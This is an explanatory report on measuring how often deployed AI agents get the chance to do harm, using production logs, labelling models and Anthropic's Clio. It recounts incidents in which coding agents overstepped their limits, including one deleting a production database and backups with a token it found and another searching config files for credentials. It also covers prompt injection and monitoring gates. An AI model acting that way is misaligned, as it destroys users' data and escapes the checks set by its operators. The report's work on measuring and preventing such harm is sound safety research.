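# Estimating how often deployed AI agents have the chance to do harm

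## What an opportunity rate is and why it is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running code, changing files, sending messages and calling other software. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to ask a person something. A tool call is one use of one tool. An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from the instruction until the agent stops, and may include two tool calls or several hundred. A trajectory is the full record of an episode: the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning if the operator keeps it.

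What an agent can damage depends heavily on where it runs. The same model can reach different data on a laptop inside a company network than on somebody's phone. A coding agent that can only edit a scratch folder cannot destroy a customer database, however badly it behaves. An opportunity is a point in an episode at which the agent could carry out a specified harmful action, and the opportunity rate is the share of episodes with at least one opportunity. Each rate is specific to one harm. An agent with access to email but not databases has many opportunities to leak a secret but none to delete a table.

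The opportunity rate is the middle term of a simple identity:

expected harmful actions = episodes × opportunity rate × propensity

Propensity is the probability that the agent takes the harmful action, given an opportunity. If an agent runs a million episodes, 2% of them contain an opportunity, and the agent takes one opportunity in 10,000, the expected number of harmful actions is two. This calculation counts at most one opportunity per episode, so propensity here covers the whole episode, even if the agent had several chances.

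The running example is a coding agent with 1,000,000 logged episodes a month. The harmful action is deleting or overwriting production data (the live data a company's service depends on) without an effective human check. An episode with at least one opportunity to do this counts once.

The agent is hypothetical, but real companies have suffered the harm. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A single call to the cloud provider Railway deleted both the database and its backups, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the automatically generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway says it restored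 the data. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit reportedly wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

### Why incidents and tests are not enough

We can't infer the propensity of coding agents from cases like these alone, because an incident requires both an agent that will do the thing and a situation that lets it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. A company whose cars drive more miles, or more difficult ones, has more chances to report a crash, so its crash count depends on how much and where the cars drive as well as how they drive. The paper contrasts such counts with a study of Waymo's cars that could compare crash outcomes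 with human benchmarks because it had a denominator, 7.14 million miles without a human driver.

An episode is roughly the agent's counterpart to a mile driven, and it has the same weakness as a measure, because some episodes offer no chance to do a particular harm. An agent fixing a typo on a machine with no credentials has no chance to delete a production database, much as a driver on an empty motorway has almost no chance to hit a pedestrian.

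Most published incident collections lack even a basic measure of how much the agents were used. *Deviant Machines* (2026) examines 18 agent incidents documented between February and September 2026, and only the report by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, included such a measure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records. The harm occurred in 184 of them (38%), and the rest are demonstrations. The paper attributes the 38% figure primarily to the mix of routes by which cases became public, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of how dangerous agents are.

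Safety tests can measure an agent's propensity to do harm without measuring how often it gets the opportunity. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent simulated tasks that it can complete with either a safe tool or a harmful one, then makes the safe tool return errors to see whether the agent switches. The designers put an opportunity in every run, so the opportunity rate is fixed at 100%. Multiplying the measured propensity by a company's total number of episodes would therefore give a forecast that is far too high.

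The opportunity rate and the propensity have to cover the same opportunities. If the propensity was measured where the safe tool keeps failing, the opportunity rate should count only real episodes in which the safe route fails, which are probably far fewer than all the episodes with database access.

Some calculations leave out the opportunity rate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines an argument that an AI system doing research would not sabotage that research, calculates the expected number of bad actions from an error rate and the total number of actions. That seems reasonable where almost any action could be the sabotage. It would be far off for deleting production data, because most tool calls cannot delete it.

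Within a test, too, a low rate of harm can have two different causes. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They split the harmful-action rate into how often a run resolved the conflict and how often that resolution was harmful. In their simulated agent environments, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a resolution, and much less from refusals. The first factor is related to the opportunity rate but differs from it, because a run in which the model found the conflict and escalated it to someone also counts as unresolved.

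In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) separated opportunity from behavior more cleanly by planting hazards in simulated office and shopping apps and logging whether each one reached the agent. One hazard was a prompt injection, an instruction placed in a record to do something outside the task. Averaged over 16 models, the injection reached the agent in 56.0% of the runs that contained every hazard at once. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all those runs and in 19.5% of the runs where it reached them. Using 10.2% as the measure of the agents' susceptibility would understate it by nearly half.

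In the same experiment, models that solved more of the hazard-free tasks also came across more of the planted hazards. A more capable model can therefore have a higher opportunity rate than its predecessor, even with the same customers and permissions, because it gets further in its tasks. This means a rate measured for one model may not hold for the next.

### What a month without incidents shows

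Suppose the coding agent in the running example completes its million episodes and nobody loses any production data. How reassuring is that?

If something has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero complications in their series of operations. If the event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the form used in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With ten trials,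 the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, so the exact formula is better for small n.

Applied to episodes, the rule says that the agent deletes production data in fewer than about three episodes per million. That is true, but it reflects the month's mix of work and permissions as much as the agent itself. A bound on the agent's propensity requires n to be the number of opportunities, so the same clean record can support very different bounds depending on how many opportunities there were.

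| Opportunities in the million episodes | Opportunity rate | Upper limit on propensity (95%) | Deletions a month at that limit if opportunities rose to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 26% | about 26,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.003% | about 3 |

The last column matters in practice because permissions change. A customer connects the agent to a live database, or an administrator broadens a credential's access to save time, and opportunities that used to be rare become routine. If the agent had only ten opportunities last month, it could still cause a disaster next month despite its perfect record. If it had 100,000, it has already shown how it behaves when opportunities are routine. The propensity of the agent with ten opportunities may be far below 26%, but ten trials are too few to tell.

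These limits assume that somebody notices every deletion and that the opportunities are independent. Ten opportunities in the same customer's nightly job, with the same instruction and the same files, are closer to one trial than to ten. An error in the count of opportunities also changes the limit. If the true number was 50,000 and not 100,000, the limit on propensity doubles to 0.006%.

### Reachable, present and latent opportunities

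So far, the phrase "could delete the database" has covered several situations. An opportunity is reachable if the agent's tools and permissions would allow the harmful action, whether or not the agent's work leads to it. It is present if the work did lead the agent to it. It is latent if it is present but the available record does not show it.

The PocketOS case contains the first two. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. But an unrelated file contained an API token, a digital key that lets software use another service, and by the founder's account Railway's setup allowed the deletion without asking for confirmation. Deletion was therefore reachable from the first tool call. It became present when the agent hit a credential problem, tried to fix it on its own and found the token. If the staging credentials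 had worked, the same agent with the same access might well have finished its task without the opportunity becoming present.

If the agent had found the token and left it alone, the log would show only that it opened a file containing a string of characters. The cloud provider's settings determine whether that string could be used to delete live data, and a log of the agent's messages and tool calls may not include those settings. A reviewer would see nothing of interest, and the opportunity would be latent.

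An opportunity can also be latent because the evidence for it is spread across the record. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 computer tasks in which individually harmless screens are dangerous in combination. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and according to the client's record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A reviewer who saw only the call that confirmed the booking would miss the danger.

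Which kind of opportunity to count depends on why one expects the agent to do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, two of which are accidental. An overeager agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. Both kinds of accident happen in situations the agent comes across while doing its task, so the relevant figure is the rate of present opportunities.

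The other two reasons are prompt injection and a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. A model that looks for chances to do harm can find any opportunity within its reach, so the opportunity only has to be reachable. With prompt injection, the attacker picks the target, which can also be anything within the agent's permissions, but only in episodes where the agent reads the attacker's text.

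The boundary between the two groups is blurry. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. It was only trying to get past the error, but the search was likely to turn reachable opportunities into present ones. The rate of present opportunities depends partly on the agent's own habits, while the rate of reachable ones depends on what people have given it access to. The second rate can never be lower than the first, so it is the safer figure to plan around when nobody knows how a new model will behave. However, it may be so high that it is little help in predicting accidents.

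### Calls and episodes

The choice of unit can change the opportunity rate by a factor of a hundred. For example, a company might run coding agents and customer support agents, and count each session as one episode. Suppose a tenth of the coding sessions contain a single irreversible call, and every support session contains one, such as sending an email to a customer.

| | Sessions | Calls per session | Total calls | Irreversible calls | Sessions with an irreversible call |
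|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Support | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 2,000 | | 205,000 | 1,100 (0.5%) | 1,100 (55%) |

Only 0.5% of all calls are irreversible, but 55% of sessions contain at least one. The figures differ because coding sessions make up half of the sessions but supply 98% of the calls. A random sample of calls would therefore consist almost entirely of coding work and include very few calls from the support agent, which takes an irreversible step in every session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of actions on the company's public API appeared irreversible, and it acknowledges that its sample is also tilted towards long workflows.

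No formula turns the share of calls into the share of sessions without further information. The 1,100 irreversible calls could, in principle, all sit inside six coding sessions of 200 calls each, and then only 0.3% of sessions would contain one. A common shortcut is to assume a constant chance per step. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) does this for harmful actions, with the formula 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps. (The paper says that doubling T more than doubles the risk when h is small. The formula gives slightly less than double: at h = 0.1%, the risk is 18% over 200 steps and 33% over 400.)

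The same formula does badly on the two agents above. It assumes that every call has the same 0.54% chance of being irreversible, so it predicts an irreversible call in 66% of the coding sessions and 3% of the support sessions. The true figures are 10% and 100%. Irreversible calls cluster in particular jobs and usually at particular moments in them, such as the last call of a support session.

The running example therefore uses episodes as its unit, which requires knowing which tool calls belong to the same episode. Anthropic can determine this for its own coding product, but it cannot reliably do so for requests that customers' agents send through its public interface.

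## Counting from production logs

The most direct way to estimate an opportunity rate is to count opportunities in the logs an operator already keeps. An analyst groups the logged tool calls into episodes and has a model answer a question about each episode, such as whether the agent could have deleted production data. The rate is the number of opportunities divided by the number of episodes. Both counts depend on choices that can change the rate several-fold.

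### What a log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including the instruction, its tools and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results, and the outputs are what the agent produces at the end. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the inputs are often stored in several places, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. The paper is about benchmark tests, but the division and the warning also apply to production logs.

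*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains logs from 635,886 runs of coding agents doing real work on public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Each log holds the prompt, the agent's reasoning, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The runs average 45.6 tool calls. File operations make up 39.9% of the calls, and shell commands (instructions to the operating system) make up 37.4%.

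Even these logs are incomplete. For 25.3% of the runs, the record doesn't identify the model. The record also often lacks the comment thread or instruction file that shaped the run, which may be somewhere in the log but can be hard to extract.

A product change can also alter what the log counts as a run. Between November 24 and December 8, 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 runs were requests for a code review, which are rare in the rest of the data. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded review requests as agent runs and then stopped. If none of those reviews contained an opportunity, including them would have lowered the opportunity rate for that fortnight by about 65% without the agents being any safer.

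### Joining calls into episodes

An operator that controls the whole agent can easily group the calls that came from one instruction. Its software creates an identifier when the instruction arrives and attaches it to every call, including calls by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Without an identifier, the analyst has to guess which calls belong together from who made them and when.

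Guessing which episode a call belongs to from its user and time works badly when people run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent product, manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. Calls that one user's agents make in the same minute can therefore belong to three different episodes.

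The analyst also has to decide where an episode ends. Richards and colleagues count each execution of the agent as a session, but they note that other studies often use the word for a whole conversation, which can contain many executions. The difference is large. They report that a Microsoft study of production logs covered 13.5 million conversations with 95.1 million turns, or about seven turns per conversation. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, so it corresponds to an episode as defined above.

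Suppose the million episodes in the running example come from conversations of seven episodes each, and 10,000 of the episodes contain an opportunity. The rate per episode is 1%. The rate per conversation can range from 1%, if the opportunities fill whole conversations, to 7%, if each one falls in a different conversation. Either unit works in the identity from the previous section, as long as the propensity is measured in the same unit.

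Follow-up requests make episodes vary more in length. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 pull requests (proposed code changes) by GitHub's own agent. After a person first stepped in, the agent's next run was 20.8 iterations and 8.4 minutes shorter. Counting each follow-up as a full episode therefore adds many short runs to the denominator. Developers also gave the agent the same issue several times, and it opened a new pull request for each attempt. These separate episodes aren't independent trials because they involve the same issue.

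Some turns involve no action. Johnston and colleagues report that 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026. If all the opportunities fall in those turns, a rate of 1% across all turns is the same as 1.7% across the turns with tool use. A reader comparing two companies' rates therefore needs to know which turns each company counted.

### Labelling with a model

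Nobody can read a million episodes, so analysts have a second model read them and answer fixed questions. In Anthropic Insights, a research tool built by Anthropic, researchers write the questions, Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample, and the tool tallies the multiple-choice and numeric answers. For an opportunity rate, the useful questions are whether an action can be undone, how much is at stake, and whether a person checks the action before it takes effect.

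*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures that help show how far to trust a model's reading of logs. The study covers 20,574 real coding sessions, 5,785 of them from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset with full records of tool calls. The model GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for breakdowns in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. It extracted 29,896 candidates, then rejected 46% of them in a second pass.

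Two kinds of mistake recurred among the rejected candidates. In some, the model had flagged behavior as bad although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. In others, it had attributed a problem to the agent when the problem depended on files missing from the log. Two people checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine.

The model then labelled the severity of the damage in each of the 16,118 remaining breakdowns, and found 1,361 with damage that was easy to reverse and 11 with damage that was hard to reverse. Severity is the label closest to what is needed to count opportunities for harm, but it was the least reliable of the six that Tang and colleagues tested. The model matched the experts' agreed answer on severity 64% of the time, compared with 96% on whether the conversation showed that the problem was resolved. The experts initially agreed on severity in only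 71% of cases, so a better model would not remove all the uncertainty.

Hard-to-reverse cases are so rare that a small rate of labelling errors can greatly change their count. If 1% of the 1,361 cases the model labelled easy to reverse were in fact hard to reverse, the true number would be about 25 instead of 11. In a further 0.91% of breakdowns, about 147, the model could not tell from the log whether there was damage.

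The count also depends on how much of the log the model reads. Tang and colleagues kept users' messages whole but cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving between 500 and 5,000 characters. This suits a search for complaints, which are in the users' messages. It would suit a search for opportunities to do harm much less, because an agent might come across a live database key in the middle of a long turn.

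Kirgis and colleagues use database deletion by a coding agent as their example of a rare event. Because deletions are rare, people can easily check each case that the model flags, so they advise the analyst to try to miss as few as possible. This is good advice for counting deletions, but there may be thousands of opportunities to delete. In that case, people can check only a sample and have to correct the total for the model's errors.

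The labelling model also needs an "unclear" label. Suppose it labels 4,000 of the million episodes as having an opportunity, 993,000 as having none, and 3,000 as unclear. Even if every definite label is right, the opportunity rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 0.7%. Publishing only the 0.4% would count every unclear episode as having no opportunity.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

In the February 2026 study mentioned earlier, Anthropic labelled real agent traffic from two sources, covering late 2025 and early 2026. The first source was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' software uses to access Claude. The sample spans thousands of customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link their calls into sessions, so it analyzed each call separately. The second source was whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code, which people use mostly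 for software engineering.

For each API call, Claude read the context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and scored the call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the levels in between and relied on Claude's general judgment, so it uses the scores to compare actions and puts less weight on any single score.

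A clustering system then grouped similar calls, and Anthropic averaged the scores in each group. The published group closest to the running example, deploying bug fixes to production web applications, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Building hidden ways to steal API keys averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which looks low if the trades used real money. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed them.

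The main results for the API calls were these:

| Claude's label | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appears irreversible | 0.8% |
| The work is software engineering | nearly 50% |

Human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. Claude identified it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If dangerous permissions are more common on complex tasks, the overall figure of 73% would overstate how often a person is involved when an agent has those permissions.

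In the Claude Code data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that rises above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But a user may step in too late to stop a deletion that takes one call and a few seconds, so an analyst who counts opportunities "without an effective human check" shouldn't always count an attentive user as a check.

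Anthropic also classified why Claude Code stopped on its own. In 12% of cases, it was asking for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it wanted approval before acting. The PocketOS agent also had a credential problem but didn't stop to ask. Logs of such stops could therefore help an analyst find episodes in which an agent was close to an opportunity to do harm.

Newer usage studies measure other things. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, examined, among other things, whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Johnston and colleagues measured how much Codex produces, how complex its tasks are, how long it runs, how many agents people run at once, and whether they reuse saved instructions. Those measures describe how much work people hand over, but an analyst can't use them to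 count the episodes that involved something the agent could destroy.

### Errors in the Anthropic labels

The figure for human involvement probably overstates the involvement Claude could see. When Anthropic checked labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a person's message that the agent is only moderating or analyzing. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate an upper bound. In a footnote, it also calls the 80% figure an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight.

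The 73% could also be too low, because a customer may have an employee review everything the agent produces before it goes out, and that review leaves no trace in the API traffic. The published figures don't show whether this error is larger than the overestimate that could result from Claude mistaking text for supervision.

Anthropic also could not separate real actions from tests. Many of the riskiest groups, including the one about stealing API keys, appear to be security evaluations. If a customer points an agent at a dummy database a thousand times to see whether it deletes anything, those calls look like a thousand chances to cause a disaster. Such tests inflate estimates of real opportunities, probably most for the gravest harms, because those are the harms people test for.

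### What 0.8% implies about opportunities

The 0.8% of tool calls labelled irreversible is about 8,000 calls in a sample of almost a million. If the calls are independent, the sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points, so labelling error matters far more. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000.

The label describes what the agent did, but an opportunity depends on what the agent could have done, so even a perfect label wouldn't measure opportunities. An agent with full control of a live database might only read a table, which is harmless and reversible, but it still had an opportunity to delete the table. Conversely, sending a customer an email is irreversible but usually what everyone wanted. The opportunity rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%, even per call.

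If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and 27% have no human involved, the share with both properties could be anywhere from 0% to 0.8%. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.2%, but this assumes that people supervise irreversible calls as often as other calls. Operators may add approvals where mistakes are permanent, or they may automate the sending of emails because it is routine. To determine the actual share, Anthropic would have to report how often the two labels occur together.

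The 0.8% figure does set a limit on the share of episodes that contain an irreversible call, if we know the average number of calls per episode. That share can't exceed the average number of irreversible calls per episode, because every such episode contains at least one. If Anthropic's customers averaged 45.6 calls per episode, as in the GitHub logs, they would average 0.8% × 45.6, or about 0.36, irreversible calls per episode, and at most about 36% of episodes could contain one. Clustering could make the true share far lower. The 36% limit is not much help in planning, but it holds however the calls are spread across episodes.

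### What a log must record

In a test environment, researchers can measure directly whether an agent reached a dangerous situation. Zhou and colleagues did this in the experiment with the pregnant spa client. Their simulated booking sites log every page they serve and every confirmed booking, including the item and the people involved. A program can check these logs to see whether the agent opened the page with the decisive fact and whether it confirmed the harmful booking, so no model has to judge the transcript.

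Zhou and colleagues found that agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led through it. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models still made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. Because the agents almost always opened the page, the researchers could rule out the explanation that they had never been shown the danger.

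They could measure this cleanly because they had written the pages and knew which fact was decisive. Nobody has marked the decisive pages in a real company's systems, but researchers can still use records from the system that the agent acts on. A database server can record which credential a request used, which database it reached, and what that credential allowed. An agent's transcript does not reliably contain any of this information.

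Sometimes the exact command isn't enough to tell whether a call was safe. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, gives the example of a command that runs a Python script, where safety depends on what is in the file. Its safety classifier can therefore open files in the workspace before classifying a command. An analyst who reads the log a month later can't do that unless someone saved the file as it was when the command ran. Shell commands make up over a third of the calls in the GitHub logs, so this could affect many labels.

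*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out more formally what can be determined from logs. It considers a company that wants to tighten the safety gate on an agent. A monitoring model scores the risk of each tool call, and the new gate would block any call that scores above a threshold. The company has logs from when every call went through, and wants to know how much harm would remain under the new gate.

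In the paper's made-up example, an episode has four calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.94. A gate that ends the episode would stop it at the third call, which would prevent harm at the fourth call but not at the second. A log that records only that the episode was harmful doesn't show which case occurred. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit on harm by as much as 2.5 times.

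A gate that refuses the call and lets the agent try again is harder to assess, because the old log contains no refusals and so no record of what the agent does after one. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to approve either of two such gates. Zhao and colleagues had also saved the state of the test environment, so they restarted the blocked episodes from the moment of refusal. This predicted harm to within 1.5 percentage points of the live results and led to the same decisions, with half as many agent calls as a live test.

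Opportunities raise the same difficulty, because an unused opportunity is also an action that never happened. As with the PocketOS token, a log may show that the agent opened a file containing a key but not whether the key worked. Zhao and colleagues prove, for their own problem, that a log may merge two episodes only if they contribute equally to the quantity in question. By the same logic, if episodes with working keys and episodes with expired keys leave identical records, collecting more episodes won't show which kind is more common.

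Saved states could also help here. An operator could restore a copy of the environment as it was when the agent opened the file, then test whether the deletion works. This is practical in a sandbox, where Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments. It is much harder when the agent was connected to a cloud provider and a dozen other live services, so in those cases the operator has to record the relevant facts during the episode.

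For the running example, a usable log would need at least the following:

| What the operator records | What the analyst can then determine |
|---|---|
| An episode identifier on every call, including those of subagents | Which calls belong to the same episode |
| Each credential the agent used or came across, with its permissions at that moment | Whether the agent could have deleted data |
| Whether each database was live or a test copy | Whether the data was production data |
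| Approvals and refusals, with times | Whether a person could have stopped the deletion before it took effect |
| The contents of any script the agent ran | What the command would have done |
| A mark on tests and evaluations | Whether anything real was at risk |

Operators can add most of these fields with little effort. Permissions are harder because they change. If an administrator narrows a credential's access on Tuesday, an analyst who looks it up on Wednesday will wrongly conclude that the agent had no opportunity to do harm in Monday's episodes.

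## Clustering usage without reading private conversations

Even if a log has all of these fields, analysts may not be allowed to read it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes four obstacles to analyzing and publishing usage data. Users share sensitive personal and business information with AI systems. Reviewing conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Competitors can learn about a company's customers from published usage data. People send millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could read.

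Anthropic promises users that Clio, its tool for studying usage, gives employees no access to raw conversations. As a result, its researchers could not inspect the data that Claude had scored for a study of agent autonomy.

Anthropic Insights, the tool mentioned in the previous section, was called Clio when Anthropic introduced it in December 2024. It shows analysts only the size and description of each group of similar conversations. Analysts can use the same method to estimate how often agents have the chance to do harm, but its privacy rules can remove many of those chances from the count.

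### How Clio works

In Clio's first step, Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled whole conversations, which gives each one the same chance of selection. At other times they sampled Claude's replies and kept one per conversation, which favors long conversations. Estimating an opportunity rate per episode requires sampling whole conversations, because longer episodes probably contain more opportunities.

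A model then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or what the user asked for. Ordinary code can count the turns. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, described the request in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. For a coding agent, the description might be "The user wanted a new column in a table of customer orders."

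Next, another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists, so a request to add a column would be close to a request to rename one and far from a request for a recipe.

The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings. It starts with k centers and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its embeddings and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values it uses secret because they could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

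Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It gets a random sample of 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the description can capture what distinguishes the cluster.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 similar clusters, merges duplicate categories and assigns each cluster to the best match. It then renames each category to fit its contents, and repeats the process until there are few enough categories at the top.

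Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that summarizes conversations has instructions to leave out private information.
2. An aggregation threshold removes clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes clusters has the same instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

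Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They define private information broadly, to include anything that identifies a specific organization, such as a 15-person business. But none of the layers mathematically guarantees privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that systems like Clio can leak private information.

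### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations into clusters without seeing the list of topics, then matched each cluster to a topic. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, it scored 84%. The researchers think the score was lower partly because Claude tended to avoid writing such conversations, which reduced the quality of the test data.

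This test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, but a conversation's topic may reveal little about whether the agent had an opportunity to do harm. Two agents fixing the same failing test could have nearly identical summaries, even if only one of them has a key to the live database. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for questions about the model's behavior, which the original tests did not cover.

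People who checked 200 conversation summaries judged 96% of them accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations about several topics sometimes left out some of the requests. Agents' episodes can be very long, so such omissions may be more common in their summaries.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 is for extracting facets. They assume that conversations average 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If an agent's episodes averaged 100,000 tokens, reading 100,000 of them at the same price would cost about $2,500. Reading all million episodes in the running example would cost about $25,000, which a company with that much traffic could probably afford.

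### Use on agents

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Its safety team ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this, looking for unanticipated harms, and used the results to refine its safeguards. The later study of agent autonomy used the same approach on individual tool calls.

In 2026, METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, also used the tool to study about 250,000 Claude Code conversations without seeing any of them. METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save, so it had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. It found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. An outside group could, in principle, study opportunities to do harm in the same way.

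OpenAI has a related method, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). Models search production conversations for signs that a user is becoming unhappy, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Another step clusters the problems they find. In one case, a user gave ambiguous instructions for an Excel macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the problem became clear only when the user complained. The method is a sensible way to find harm that has happened, but it would miss most opportunities for harm that an agent didn't take, because a user has no reason to complain about a database that the agent left alone.

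### From clusters to an opportunity rate

An analyst can estimate an opportunity rate by adding a facet for whether the agent could have deleted or overwritten production data at any point in the episode without an effective human check. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". Claude should answer from the full trajectory, not from the two-sentence summary of the request.

The "no" option is as important as the "cannot tell" option. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions.

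The exact wording of a question matters too, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks. In the 2026 pilot, outside researchers tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. For a question about agents, the public GitHub logs collected by Richards and colleagues would probably be a better test.

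Once Claude has answered the question for every episode, each cluster has a share of episodes with an opportunity. The overall rate is the average of these shares, weighted by the size of each cluster:

opportunity rate = sum over all clusters of (cluster's share of episodes × share of its episodes with an opportunity)

For example, suppose the operator samples 100,000 of the million episodes, Claude labels them all correctly, and 600 contain an opportunity:

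| Type of work | Episodes | Share with an opportunity | Episodes with an opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code without database access | 70,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Testing code on a copy of a database | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Updating live services | 6,000 | 5% | 300 |
| Workflows used by only one customer each | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

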